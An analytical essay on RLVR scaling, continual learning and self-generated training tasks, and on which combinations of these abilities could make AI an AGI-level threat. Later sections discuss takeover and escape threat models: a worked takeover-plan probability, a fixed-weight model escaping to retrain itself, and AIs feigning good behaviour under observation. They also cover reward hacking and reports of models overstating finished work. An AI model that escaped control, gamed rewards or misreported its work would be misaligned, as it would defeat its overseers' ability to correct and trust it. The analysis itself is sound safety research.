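So RLVR can build new skills out of parts that pretraining supplied, provided something gets the model to its first successes. How much the distinction matters in practice depends on whether the model can retry and whether anyone can recognise a success. A model trying to break into a server can make 256 attempts and check which one worked, so the ability it had before RLVR is already usable. A model negotiating with a supplier gets only one meeting, so raising its success rate from 2% to 90% is as useful as giving it a new ability.

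### What more computing buys

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out how the results of RLVR grow with computing power. The success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, R_0 the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the amount of computing that achieves half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1 reaches 40% at C_mid, about 56% with ten times as much computing, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted the second half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from the first half.

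That makes training more predictable, but it also means a given model and method reach a limit. Longer reasoning raised that limit, as did using a larger model, which overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. However, the curve describes performance on new problems from the same collection the model trained on, so it doesn't measure the rate at which skill spreads to other work.

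Ord reaches a gloomier estimate in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On a mathematics contest, a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model reason a hundred times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that achieving the second gain through training would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He then considers the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to require about 100 times as much pretraining. Other researchers estimate that matching this step would take roughly 1,000 times as much reasoning during use. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning for the same gain, so by this estimate it would have to increase about a million-fold.

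Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out.

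The figure of a million comes from multiplying several rough estimates from different models and tests. Training and reasoning time are also harder to separate than Ord's analysis suggests because, as he notes, reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of long reasoning. In one comparison, the trained model could use about 30 times as much reasoning. Models have become much stronger since he wrote, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether his exchange rate has held.

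### Does skill carry over to other work?

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3 with 14 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests outside mathematics and programming, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its results on every other test. Training on worked solutions usually caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, although Qwen scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions after training on worked solutions.

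Their explanation separates the choice of a strategy z from its execution:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Reinforcement learning makes a model favour the strategies that worked in training, and this preference carries over to new tasks to the extent that the model represents them similarly to the training tasks. This helps when a new task needs the same strategies and hurts when it needs one that training suppressed. For instance, a model trained on contest problems might learn to work everything out from the numbers it is given. In an accounts department, it might then try to explain a missing return from the records alone, when phoning the warehouse would often be quicker.

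Skills transfer better between problems in the same field. Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models coped with harder versions of the same problem. After training on rotating balls and rotating boxes separately, they also coped with a rotating ball in a rotating box. They did worst when the test required a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a particular starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever.

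Transfer to tasks without an answer key is harder to measure, because people have to judge each result. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but he gave no figures. He also said his one bit of real uncertainty, even over ten years, was about tasks without an answer key, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

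### Excel lessons and the example of GPT-2

Patel sees the industry that builds training environments as evidence that something is missing from current models. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that there is no point in training models to use Excel beforehand if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

Patel illustrates this with a biologist at a dinner who had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that this was a textbook problem and one could easily train a model for it. Patel accepts that one could, but notes that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist will have another small task of this kind tomorrow. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each of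 these tasks. He adds that a company that expected to automate its own AI researchers soon would hardly bother to teach its models to make a consultant's presentation slides.

The last point is weaker than the rest. An environment that teaches Excel may pay for itself within months, so a company might well build it even if it expected better methods in two years. Teaching a common skill once, before release, is also cheaper than having every copy learn it. Patel concedes this for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of any job is specific to one company.

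Amodei replies that companies don't build environments in order to cover every skill, and he compares the situation with the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, which amounts to a crude linear regression. In his view, reinforcement learning began with math contests, has moved on to programming and is now spreading to many other tasks. He expects this variety to produce general ability as it did before.

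On this view, the mixed results of Cheng and colleagues are to be expected, since a model trained only on mathematics is still at the GPT-1 stage. The analogy is weak in one respect, because developers could collect text that millions of people had already written on a wide range of subjects, whereas someone has to build each training environment, and the builders choose what they can check and sell. Ord also suspects that, because each reward carries little information, models will become strong in the areas companies train but gain fewer of the unexpected abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

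Patel also asked why anyone builds the environments if models already learn so well from their context. Amodei's answer doesn't fully address this, because a model may generalise well enough to do passable work in an unfamiliar job and still not improve much with practice. An experiment could test Amodei's claim by training models on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, then measuring how well each model first does on a new kind of task and how quickly it improves. If the models trained on more kinds of task improved faster, Patel's objection would be much weaker.

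### Could models write their own tasks?

If variety is what matters, the supply of tasks becomes the bottleneck. A gigawatt of computing costs very roughly $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. At $10 per million tokens, $3 billion pays for 300 trillion tokens. If each task takes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, that is enough for nearly a billion tasks.

People can't write that many environments. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) considers a large AI company spending $1 billion, which could buy 10 million environments at $100 each, about the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. One piece of work can often yield a batch of similar environments, but these add little variety. Redwood Research thinks such spending would be reasonable, because the computing needed to train on one hard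 programming task may itself cost between $10 and $1,000.

Redwood Research mainly argues against expecting a sudden jump in progress from better environments. Some people had expected one because they thought early environments were so poor that good ones would push progress far above its trend. Redwood Research answers that better environments had already contributed much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and that the trend consists of such advances and would have slowed without new ones. Expecting progress to stay on trend is a sound default, though it allows for exceptions. Redwood Research counts one or two breakthroughs in twenty years that clearly broke the trend.

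Models that wrote their own tasks could be another exception. In some fields it is fairly clear how this would work. For example, one copy of the model plants an error in a correct ledger and, having planted it, can also write the checker. Other copies try to find the error. If they all succeed, the first copy makes the next error subtler, and if they all fail, it makes the next one easier to find, because the weights change only when some copies succeed and others fail. The same method works wherever a problem is easier to create than to solve, such as when one program breaks working code for another to repair.

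Reinforcement learning works less well where the grader has to understand the job. A model that graded its own letters to late payers would reward the letters that fit what it already believed about persuasion. A flawed checker is worse than none, because over thousands of attempts the model will find the flaw and training will reinforce exploiting it. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that AIs would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves, and guessed that they would first need to complete day-long tasks with 80% reliability, perhaps three years later. It also expected the effect to build up gradually, with AIs helping people make mediocre environments before they could make good ones alone. That guess predates the much stronger models of 2026.

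Self-play removes the need for a task writer in contests, because a system that plays against a copy of itself always has an opponent of its own strength. It wins about half its games, the rate at which each result gives the most information, and the rules decide who won. Self-play helped DeepMind's Go programs become far better than any person. But Ord writes in an essay for Oxford AIGI that the company had an agent that was superhuman at Go and couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child, and that training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Two copies that negotiated with each other would also become experts at negotiating with that copy, which may be poor preparation for negotiating with a finance director. Self-play can make a system very good at a game that somebody has already defined, but it doesn't by itself make the system good at a wide range of tasks.

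### Practice on ordinary text

Existing text covers nearly every subject, and the answer to "what comes next?" is already in the text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses this to turn text into RLVR tasks. The model reads the beginning of a passage, reasons in writing, and then predicts the next token, making several attempts at the same position. Each prediction that matches the real text gets a positive reward, and the others get nothing. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does something similar with the next segment of text instead of a single token. Neither method needs people to write tasks or label answers.

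*RLP* (2025) replaces the pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. The reward for a piece of reasoning c is how much it improves the prediction of the real next token x_t:

r = log p(x_t | earlier text, c) − log p(x_t | earlier text)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative, so the model gets useful feedback even when it would have guessed wrong. The benefits remained after both models received the same further training, and were largest on tests that require a lot of reasoning.

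This method takes far more computation than pretraining, which learns from every token in a single pass. With eight attempts of 500 tokens each, the model has to write 4,000 tokens to learn from one. The 300 trillion tokens in the earlier estimate would cover 75 billion positions, less than 1% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens that Ord gives for GPT-4's training text. Reasoning wouldn't help at most positions anyway, because the next token is either obvious or impossible to work out. The developer would have to pick out places where reasoning helps, such as the last line of a proof or the diagnosis at the end of a case report.

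One objection is that the same money could buy a larger model, which would predict text better without any reasoning and would also learn more from later reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues' result, in which the larger model needed a sixth of the computing, supports this. A fair test would therefore compare both options at the same total cost. The objection weakens as developers run out of good text, because a larger model needs more of it, whereas reasoning gets more out of the text they have. Larger models also cost more every time someone uses them.

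If the method worked at scale, it could give reinforcement learning the kind of broad training data that the internet gave GPT-2, and it might make models' abilities much less uneven. It would still reward a model for predicting what people wrote, which is a different skill from getting a late payer to pay. No text covers the pump firm's return codes. To become expert in them, the copy in the accounts department would have to create its own exercises from a few dozen examples and train on them there, with a tiny fraction of the developer's computing power.

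## Which combinations of the two abilities would be dangerous?

A model that could set its own exercises after release and train on them would have both abilities. But one may well arrive before the other. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, argued around the end of 2025 that continual learning could come first and might alert the world to AGI while the danger was still some way off.

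### Broad and shallow, narrow and deep

Pretraining gives a model some ability in almost everything, because text covers almost everything, but Nesov considers that ability shallow. He based this on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models when he wrote. After seeing them, he was fairly confident that pretraining with 2026 computing power wouldn't make models good enough at learning from context to work around their other weaknesses.

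Reinforcement learning produces deep, creative ability, but only in the skill it is applied to. Researchers used to struggle to make it work for most skills, but starting from a pretrained model largely solved that problem, and RLVR now works reliably for many narrow skills. As evidence of depth, Nesov cites gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which RLVR achieved even with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, much smaller than the largest models he had in mind.

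People choose these skills before release, which leads to jaggedness, meaning a model can be superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that look similar. Outside the chosen skills, it relies on what it learned in pretraining. Nesov therefore thinks AGI requires some general form of reinforcement learning, at least with the computing power available in the next few years.

An assistant that kept learning, but only at the shallow level of pretraining, would pick up the pump firm's return codes, the duplicate invoices and the finance director's preferences. It would be worth far more than an assistant that forgot them, and people would lose jobs to it. But it wouldn't become a brilliant negotiator or strategist, so Nesov doesn't expect it to be notably better at disempowering humanity.

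Nesov makes an exception for models that apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to themselves. Such a model would notice a skill it lacked, build a training task with checkable answers, and train itself on it. This would amount to general reinforcement learning, but the company that made the model might well sell it as continual learning too. One participant in the online discussion of Nesov's argument hoped that the shallow kind of continual learning would get a different name and a detailed public account of how it worked.

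The first premise is the most out of date. GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games almost perfectly, much better than any model Nesov could have seen in 2025, although this doesn't show that a model can learn for months. The premise that models gain deep skill only in the areas people train them on is also uncertain, since Amodei expects training on enough different tasks to produce general ability.

Even if both premises hold, shallow learning could still make a small risk several times larger, though it could matter much less than depth. In an invented example, a takeover plan has ten stages, all of which must succeed. Six of them draw on skills that RLVR has trained, and the model has a 95% chance at each. The other four draw on shallow knowledge, and it has a 30% chance at each. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.95⁶ × 0.3⁴, or about 0.6%. If continual learning raises the model's chance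 at each of the four weak stages to 50%, the plan's chance of success rises to 4.6%. If general reinforcement learning raises it to 95%, the plan's chance rises to 60%. An AI could also choose a plan that avoids its weak points.

### Four possible systems

| Continual learning | Reinforcement learning | A concrete system | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Narrow | A model with fixed weights that is superb at programming and hacking but mediocre at negotiation | Serious harm where its trained skills are enough |
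| Present | Narrow | An assistant that updates an adapter every night from the pump firm's emails. By June it knows the firm as well as the graduate does, but it negotiates no better than in January | Replace many office workers, and keep up better with opponents who change their methods |
| Absent | General | A model that wrote its own tasks in thousands of trades before release, after which the developer fixed its weights. It negotiates better than any person, but no better on its hundredth day than on its first | Expert work in almost any field that existed at release, including AI research |
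| Present | General | An agent that notices it is losing negotiations, builds itself a way to practise, trains overnight and keeps the skill | Learn whatever a long contest or a broken chip factory demands |

The expert model with fixed weights would probably be more dangerous than the assistant that learns every night. Its weights are fixed because the developer decided to stop training it. If the model escaped with enough computing power and knew how its developer had trained it, it could gain both abilities by running the same procedure on whatever it had encountered since, mixing in some old material to limit forgetting. The assistant would have a harder task, because it would first have to discover how to make reinforcement learning general.

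General reinforcement learning therefore comes closer than continual learning to being a sufficient sign of a threat. It isn't sufficient by itself, because an AI also needs access to computers and a reason to act against people.

### Three objections

One participant objected that continual learning would make models more dangerous by greatly lengthening the tasks they can complete. Suppose, as a simple model, that an AI has a 1% chance per working hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. It has an even chance of finishing a 69-hour job (ln 2 / 0.01 ≈ 69). If it learns from experience to avoid three quarters of these mistakes, it has the same chance of finishing a 277-hour job, which is about seven working weeks.

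Nesov can correctly reply that the AI hasn't become more inventive at any step, but persistence is itself one of the requirements for an AGI-level threat. The objection is most serious for AI research, because so much of that work is programming, which companies already train models to do in depth. A model that could pursue a research problem for seven weeks might help find the general method it lacked. The objection is compatible with Nesov's claim, which is only that continual learning doesn't obviously lead to AGI by itself. But it does undermine the comforting idea that the two abilities will develop independently.

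Others in the discussion worried that a weak form of continual learning would lead to a strong one. Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning did. GPT-3 demonstrated in-context learning in 2020, and developers were still improving it years later. One participant hoped that AIs would learn badly before they learned well, which would give people some time to take the danger seriously.

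Cursor's Composer already learns from its users through reinforcement learning, so there seems to be no sharp boundary between the shallow form and Nesov's exception. People still choose which skills Composer should learn and write its rewards. A company could hand these jobs to the model one at a time, so a series of modest product updates might end in a model that trains itself. Safety therefore depends on who chooses the skill and who judges the result, and a company could report both.

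A third objection is that many shallow learners might together amount to a deep one. Byrnes comes close to this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which lists merging the weight updates of cloned AIs as one way a machine could surpass a human brain. A thousand copies that each spent six months in a different job would have 500 years of experience between them. But if they only pooled their memories, they would have a very broad collection of local knowledge and no more depth than before.

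Selection would change this. Suppose each of 1,000 copies handles late payers slightly differently, and every month all of them adopt the method that brought in the most money. The best of 1,000 normally distributed results is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Even if method accounts for only a tenth of the variance in results and luck for the rest, the winning method is on average about 3.2 × √0.1 ≈ 1 standard deviation better than the average method. The copies can then vary that method and repeat the process.

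In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that this combination of generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them lets science go beyond existing knowledge. He thought the models available in mid-2025 did not have it to any significant degree. A population of copies that had it would in effect be doing reinforcement learning, without anyone building a training environment. But the method needs many attempts and a measurable result, which are available when chasing late payers but probably not in a standoff with a government.

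### Would continual learning alert the public?

Nesov expects job losses to draw attention to AGI. He thinks most people will have little reason to care about it if chatbots remain just better search engines, but an assistant that takes over office jobs would give the public and politicians objective grounds for alarm. Another participant added that a model that remembers and develops would seem less like a tool and more like a person, which many people would find disturbing in itself.

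A sceptic in the discussion doubted that the public notices particular technical advances. He described a university professor who, in early 2024, gave students extra credit for telling ChatGPT that he was the world's leading expert in his field. The professor believed that the model was learning this from them and would retain it in other conversations. People who already think chatbots learn from every user won't be surprised when one does. The sceptic expected general progress and wider use to raise concern as much as any particular advance would.

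Events in 2026 mostly support Nesov. The clearest causes of alarm were Astra's hacking skill and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere by agents whose weights were fixed. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and started to rewrite its safety rules. Hacking is the kind of hand-picked skill that RLVR trains well, so Nesov's account of deep but narrow ability fits these events better than his forecast about attention does. Composer's frequent updates, the nearest thing on the market to continual learning, don't seem to have caused comparable concern.

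This is only a partial test, because no company had released the kind of assistant he had in mind, and a company's reaction is a poor guide to what voters think. Job losses might still alarm many more people than the break-ins did, but that alarm might not make AI safer. One participant expected most of the political effort to go into protecting jobs, and thought opponents of regulation would still find it easy to weaken safety laws.

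### An agent that learns from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes systems that would have both abilities. Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton has received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They argue that AI has nearly exhausted the useful knowledge in human text and will have to produce its own data. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs, many written by human mathematicians, and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

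Silver and Sutton's agents would operate over long streams of experience instead of in short conversations. A health assistant might track someone's sleep and exercise for years and adjust its advice as it learned what helped. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow this adaptation to happen by any means, including changes in context, so their proposal doesn't strictly require updating the model's weights.

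The proposed agents would also learn from grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action. In much of today's training, an expert judges an answer, such as a cake recipe, without trying it. With a grounded reward, someone would bake the cake and report how it tasted, so the agent could discover good recipes that the expert would have rejected. Such signals are plentiful and include profits, exam results, energy use and crop yields, so nobody would have to build a grading program for every skill. The proposal offers this as a solution to the shortage of training environments.

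To let people steer the agent, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

r = w₁ × (hours of sleep) + w₂ × (steps taken) − w₃ × (resting heart rate)

The agent learns to maximise the total of r over time. A second learning process adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to make the user more satisfied. If the agent exhausts its user, the user's complaints should lead the second process to give more weight to sleep. In their version, a neural network would choose and combine the signals, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

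Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals would give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that reasoning unlike ours could be harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits. An agent that kept learning could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. Gaining experience also takes time, since even an AI-designed drug needs real trials, and they think this might slow self-improvement.

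The main weakness of Silver and Sutton's proposal is that the most important real-world signals are slow and noisy, which limits how quickly an agent could learn from them. However, they also want agents to build a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so that the agent can plan without trying everything. The better that model became, the less the agent would have to wait for real-world results, so this limit would weaken as the system grew more capable.

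### Why Byrnes expects such a learner to turn on people

Byrnes agrees with much of this picture of future AI and is alarmed by it. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he looks for ways an agent could score well on the proposed rewards while doing something terrible. An agent rewarded for steps could fasten the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise under threat of death. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward depends on satisfaction, the agent could force people to say they are satisfied.

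The second learning process doesn't reassure Byrnes, because if every available combination of signals rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough, a clever way of choosing between combinations won't help. Programmers can now correct such mistakes by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects that to work, and to make money, until an AI plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. It would then behave well under observation while looking for a way to escape the programmers' control.

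His own forecast concerns what he calls brain-like AGI, which nobody has invented yet. It would have a world model, a part that proposes plans and a part that judges how good each plan is. The judging part would learn from rewards much as the deep Q-network did, but it would keep learning, and changing the system's weights, for as long as the system runs. This has one safety benefit, which is that the rewards would soon correct most mistaken judgements. But the correction would come too late if a mistake had already led the system to send a copy of itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function.

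Byrnes considers language models safer mainly because most of their behaviour comes from imitating people. In a rough example, he supposes that a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on people's preferences, and 30% after RLVR. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and later training multiplies it by only 300. So the model gets almost all its competence from imitating people in pretraining. It also picks up much of their ordinary decency, because people who are kind in the training text usually aren't preparing to betray someone.

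A brain-like system wouldn't imitate in this way. In Byrnes's example, a system that watched a man queue for ice cream would learn what he wants and what queuing leads to, but it wouldn't want to queue itself unless it already wanted ice cream. It could learn all about kindness in the same way and use that only to manipulate people. Most humans also care about fitting in and about each other, which Byrnes attributes to rewards built into the brain. Nobody knows how to write those rewards as code, so he expects a system with any other reward to be ruthless by default.

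Byrnes also expects this kind of AI to arrive suddenly. As evidence that a compact general learning algorithm exists, he points to the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. People with the same brain design that evolved in Africa invented farming and rockets, and a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours. Byrnes guesses that an equivalent AI could be trained from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. Because it couldn't start by copying human text, most of the work would go into making it useful at all. After that, he thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most two years, for it to reach superintelligence, meaning it would figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. This might happen before anyone had sold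 it as a product.

### Does the learner have to start from scratch?

The best reply to Byrnes is that a system could have both abilities without being the kind he describes. Developers could add lasting memory, weight updates and more general reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. The system would still start from what the model learned from human text, and it would probably improve in stages, through products whose failures people could study. A reader with experience of modelling the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, similarly suggested in response to *Foom & Doom 1* that language models may lack equivalents of such structures, and that AGI would look like a language model with some parts added.

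This route has working precursors, including Composer and self-distillation, while brain-like AGI has none that can compete with a language model. Byrnes says in one essay that he believes language models will never become superintelligent, but that he won't argue for it there. Another reader complained that his most controversial claims rest on intuition. A third, in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, cited AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already discovered much of how the cortex works. If so, fewer sudden discoveries may remain.

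The human starting point offers less protection than it seems to, though. Byrnes himself expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's ability, since RLVR rewards success whether or not the model achieved it honestly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives some support for this concern, describing models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These ordinary faults are far from plotting a takeover, but a model that acquired both abilities through much more reinforcement learning might lose much of the decency that makes the gradual route attractive.

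The suddenness is easier to question. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that once AIs match the best humans, each tenfold increase in computing will improve them by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. To get 3 standard deviations beyond the best human, which the reply treats as strongly superhuman, an AI would then need 10^(3/1.2), or about 300, times as much computing. If matching the best humans took a large data centre, that increase could take years. But if it took one graphics card, as Byrnes guesses, a university department could obtain the 300 cards needed, so the dispute depends on his estimate of how little computing a brain-like learner needs.

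Byrnes has some hope, because he thinks programmers will be able to choose the reward directly, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly. He is looking for rewards that would make a machine care about people, and he argues that this work has to happen while brain-like systems still look unimpressive. On the gradual route, continual learning and general reinforcement learning could serve as early warnings, because people would see weak forms of both before strong ones. But on the route Byrnes describes, they might appear together in a little-known project, leaving at most two years to respond.

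## Could AI become an AGI-level threat without either ability?

Dario Amodei thinks AI could transform the world before any model can learn on the job. He told Patel in February 2026 that training on a broad range of tasks, combined with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AIs that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can do any work a person can do through a computer screen, and have some way to act on the physical world. He wasn't certain, but he expected existing methods to get a large part of the way there. He also thought perhaps all the dangers he described in an earlier essay could arise without continual learning.

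### Models that already know the job or can read about it

Amodei says a pretrained model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics, and he thinks more training might make models better than people at everything. Such a model wouldn't need general reinforcement learning for any existing field, because its training would already have made it deeply skilled in all of them.

The model would pick up local details through in-context learning, which Amodei describes as similar to human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. His main example is programming, where a new programmer may need six months to learn a company's codebase, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. He said that unfamiliarity with the user's company is not among the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

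Patel objected that a codebase is unusual because it contains much of what workers in other jobs keep in their heads. Amodei answered that in programming, then, everything a newcomer has to learn fits into the context. Both points seem right. The pump firm's duplicate invoices are in its records, so a model could find them in an afternoon, but the finance director may never have written down why she distrusts certain forecasts. Amodei discussed a similar case, a video editor who has to learn an employer's taste. He suggested that a model could study past edits, read what viewers write online and ask the staff questions. That would recover some unwritten knowledge, but only what people can put into words.

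An AI with a large enough head start might not need to learn much during a conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI starts with a skill of 60 and never improves, while its opponents start at 40 and gain one point a month. The AI stays ahead for 20 months. Its inability to learn makes no difference if it can win in that time, but may decide the outcome of a longer conflict. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for a short conflict.

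### What workers learn from their mistakes

Patel (2025) made the opposing case in a June essay. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results about five out of ten. His human editors became extremely good because they noticed small things about the audience and his taste, but he had no comparable way to improve a model. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence.

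Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next one. No beginner could play well just from reading notes, however good they were. Patel saw a similar problem in Claude Code, which replaces long sessions with summaries. It often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

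Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast problems, but companies hadn't made this easy. He also thought that in most useful work, models were limited by something other than their inability to learn on the job. In mid-2025 they couldn't match what a software engineer could do in three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at working independently. Models have since learned to handle much longer programming jobs with fixed weights, which supports his view.

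Patel's evidence is also about what makes a good employee, and a model that edits videos badly may still be an excellent hacker. His evidence is more relevant to a long conflict, since an AI would be easier to outlast if it kept abandoning its best ideas because its notes left out the reasons for them.

### AIs that invent the missing abilities

AIs that lack both abilities might still discover how to build them. Much AI research suits RLVR, because a program can check whether a new method trains a better model. Companies could therefore train models to do this research before any model can learn whatever job it is given. Those models would then look for ways to give their successors continual learning and general reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, where an AI designs and develops its own successor fully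 autonomously. It adds that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable.

A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, made this argument in a comment on Patel's essay. The co-author expects progress in algorithms to speed up once AIs program better than any person, and again once they do all the research. Learning on the job might then arrive within months instead of the years it would take at the normal pace. The first version could be crude. *AI 2027* describes developers training the AI on recent experience every week, then every day, and finding a more elegant method later.

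Greenblatt also expects AIs to automate AI research before they learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. He thinks that models mainly need to judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each piece of feedback, and that they are improving at both. He roughly estimates that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If AIs found an algorithm that learned as well as a brain from the same amount of computation, companies could almost immediately train systems far more capable than any person. An algorithm that needed much more computation would leave more time to react.

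In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's basic ability to learn will find the algorithm behind general intelligence, which people have been looking for for most of a century.

But an inventor doesn't need to have the ability it invents. Natural selection has no foresight and can't learn as an animal does, yet over hundreds of millions of years it produced brains that learn. AIs could search much faster, because they can try a new training method on a small model within hours and save what worked as code and notes. Patel's doubt is more justified if the discovery depends on judgement built up over years, such as a sense of which failed experiments are worth retrying.

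If the indirect route works, both abilities might still be necessary for an AGI-level threat, since the final system would have them. But they would be a later warning sign than automated AI research, because they could first appear inside a company whose research was already moving unusually fast.

### Skills that need practice in the outside world

Automated researchers might also be good at research and little else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AIs get good at what they practise, and that they can't practise most things in a data centre cut off from the economy.

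Programming is the main exception in Reed's account. The internet is full of actual programs, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Training a model on descriptions and advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Where there are no examples, a model can't be helped by the better sample efficiency many people hope for, which means learning more from each example.

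Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because AIs can't tell whether a simulation is accurate if they don't yet understand the task. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will pay for a new product. Reed therefore expects isolated AI researchers to produce higher test scores without much real improvement, and thinks superintelligence will have to come from using AI throughout the economy.

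The obvious reply is that the AIs only need to invent a good learning algorithm, which can then learn everything else once it has access to the world. Reed answers that they would need a diverse set of real problems to find the best algorithm, as evolution did. This is the weakest step in his argument. Human brains can learn things that evolution never tested them on, as Byrnes's example of rockets shows. AI researchers could develop an algorithm on some kinds of tasks and test it on very different ones, such as unfamiliar games, private codebases and scientific data. Passing those tests wouldn't guarantee success in diplomacy, but it would be good evidence of a general ability to learn.

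AI companies are already part of the economy. Millions of people use their models, and Cursor trains on its users' reactions. A commenter on Reed's essay expected companies to start with industries where AI is easy to introduce, then use that experience to make their models more general. Reed accepts that a company could build factories and have its workers wear cameras. That would be slow and expensive, but Reed argues only that practice will limit the speed of progress. His argument is therefore compatible with a threat that develops as people use AI more.

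Reed is also arguing about something more demanding than an AGI-level threat. He doubts that automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, including running a large company or curing Alzheimer's disease. His argument is less reassuring about hacking and sabotage, which an AI can practise inside a data centre, than about plans that require it to outmanoeuvre governments for years. Another commenter added that an AI that had wiped out humanity would face a situation for which its training was useless. That might stop it from spreading to other stars, but it would be too late to help people.

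### How much AI research do AIs already do?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, which counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at level 3 or above in more than 90% of the work and at level 5 in none of it. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

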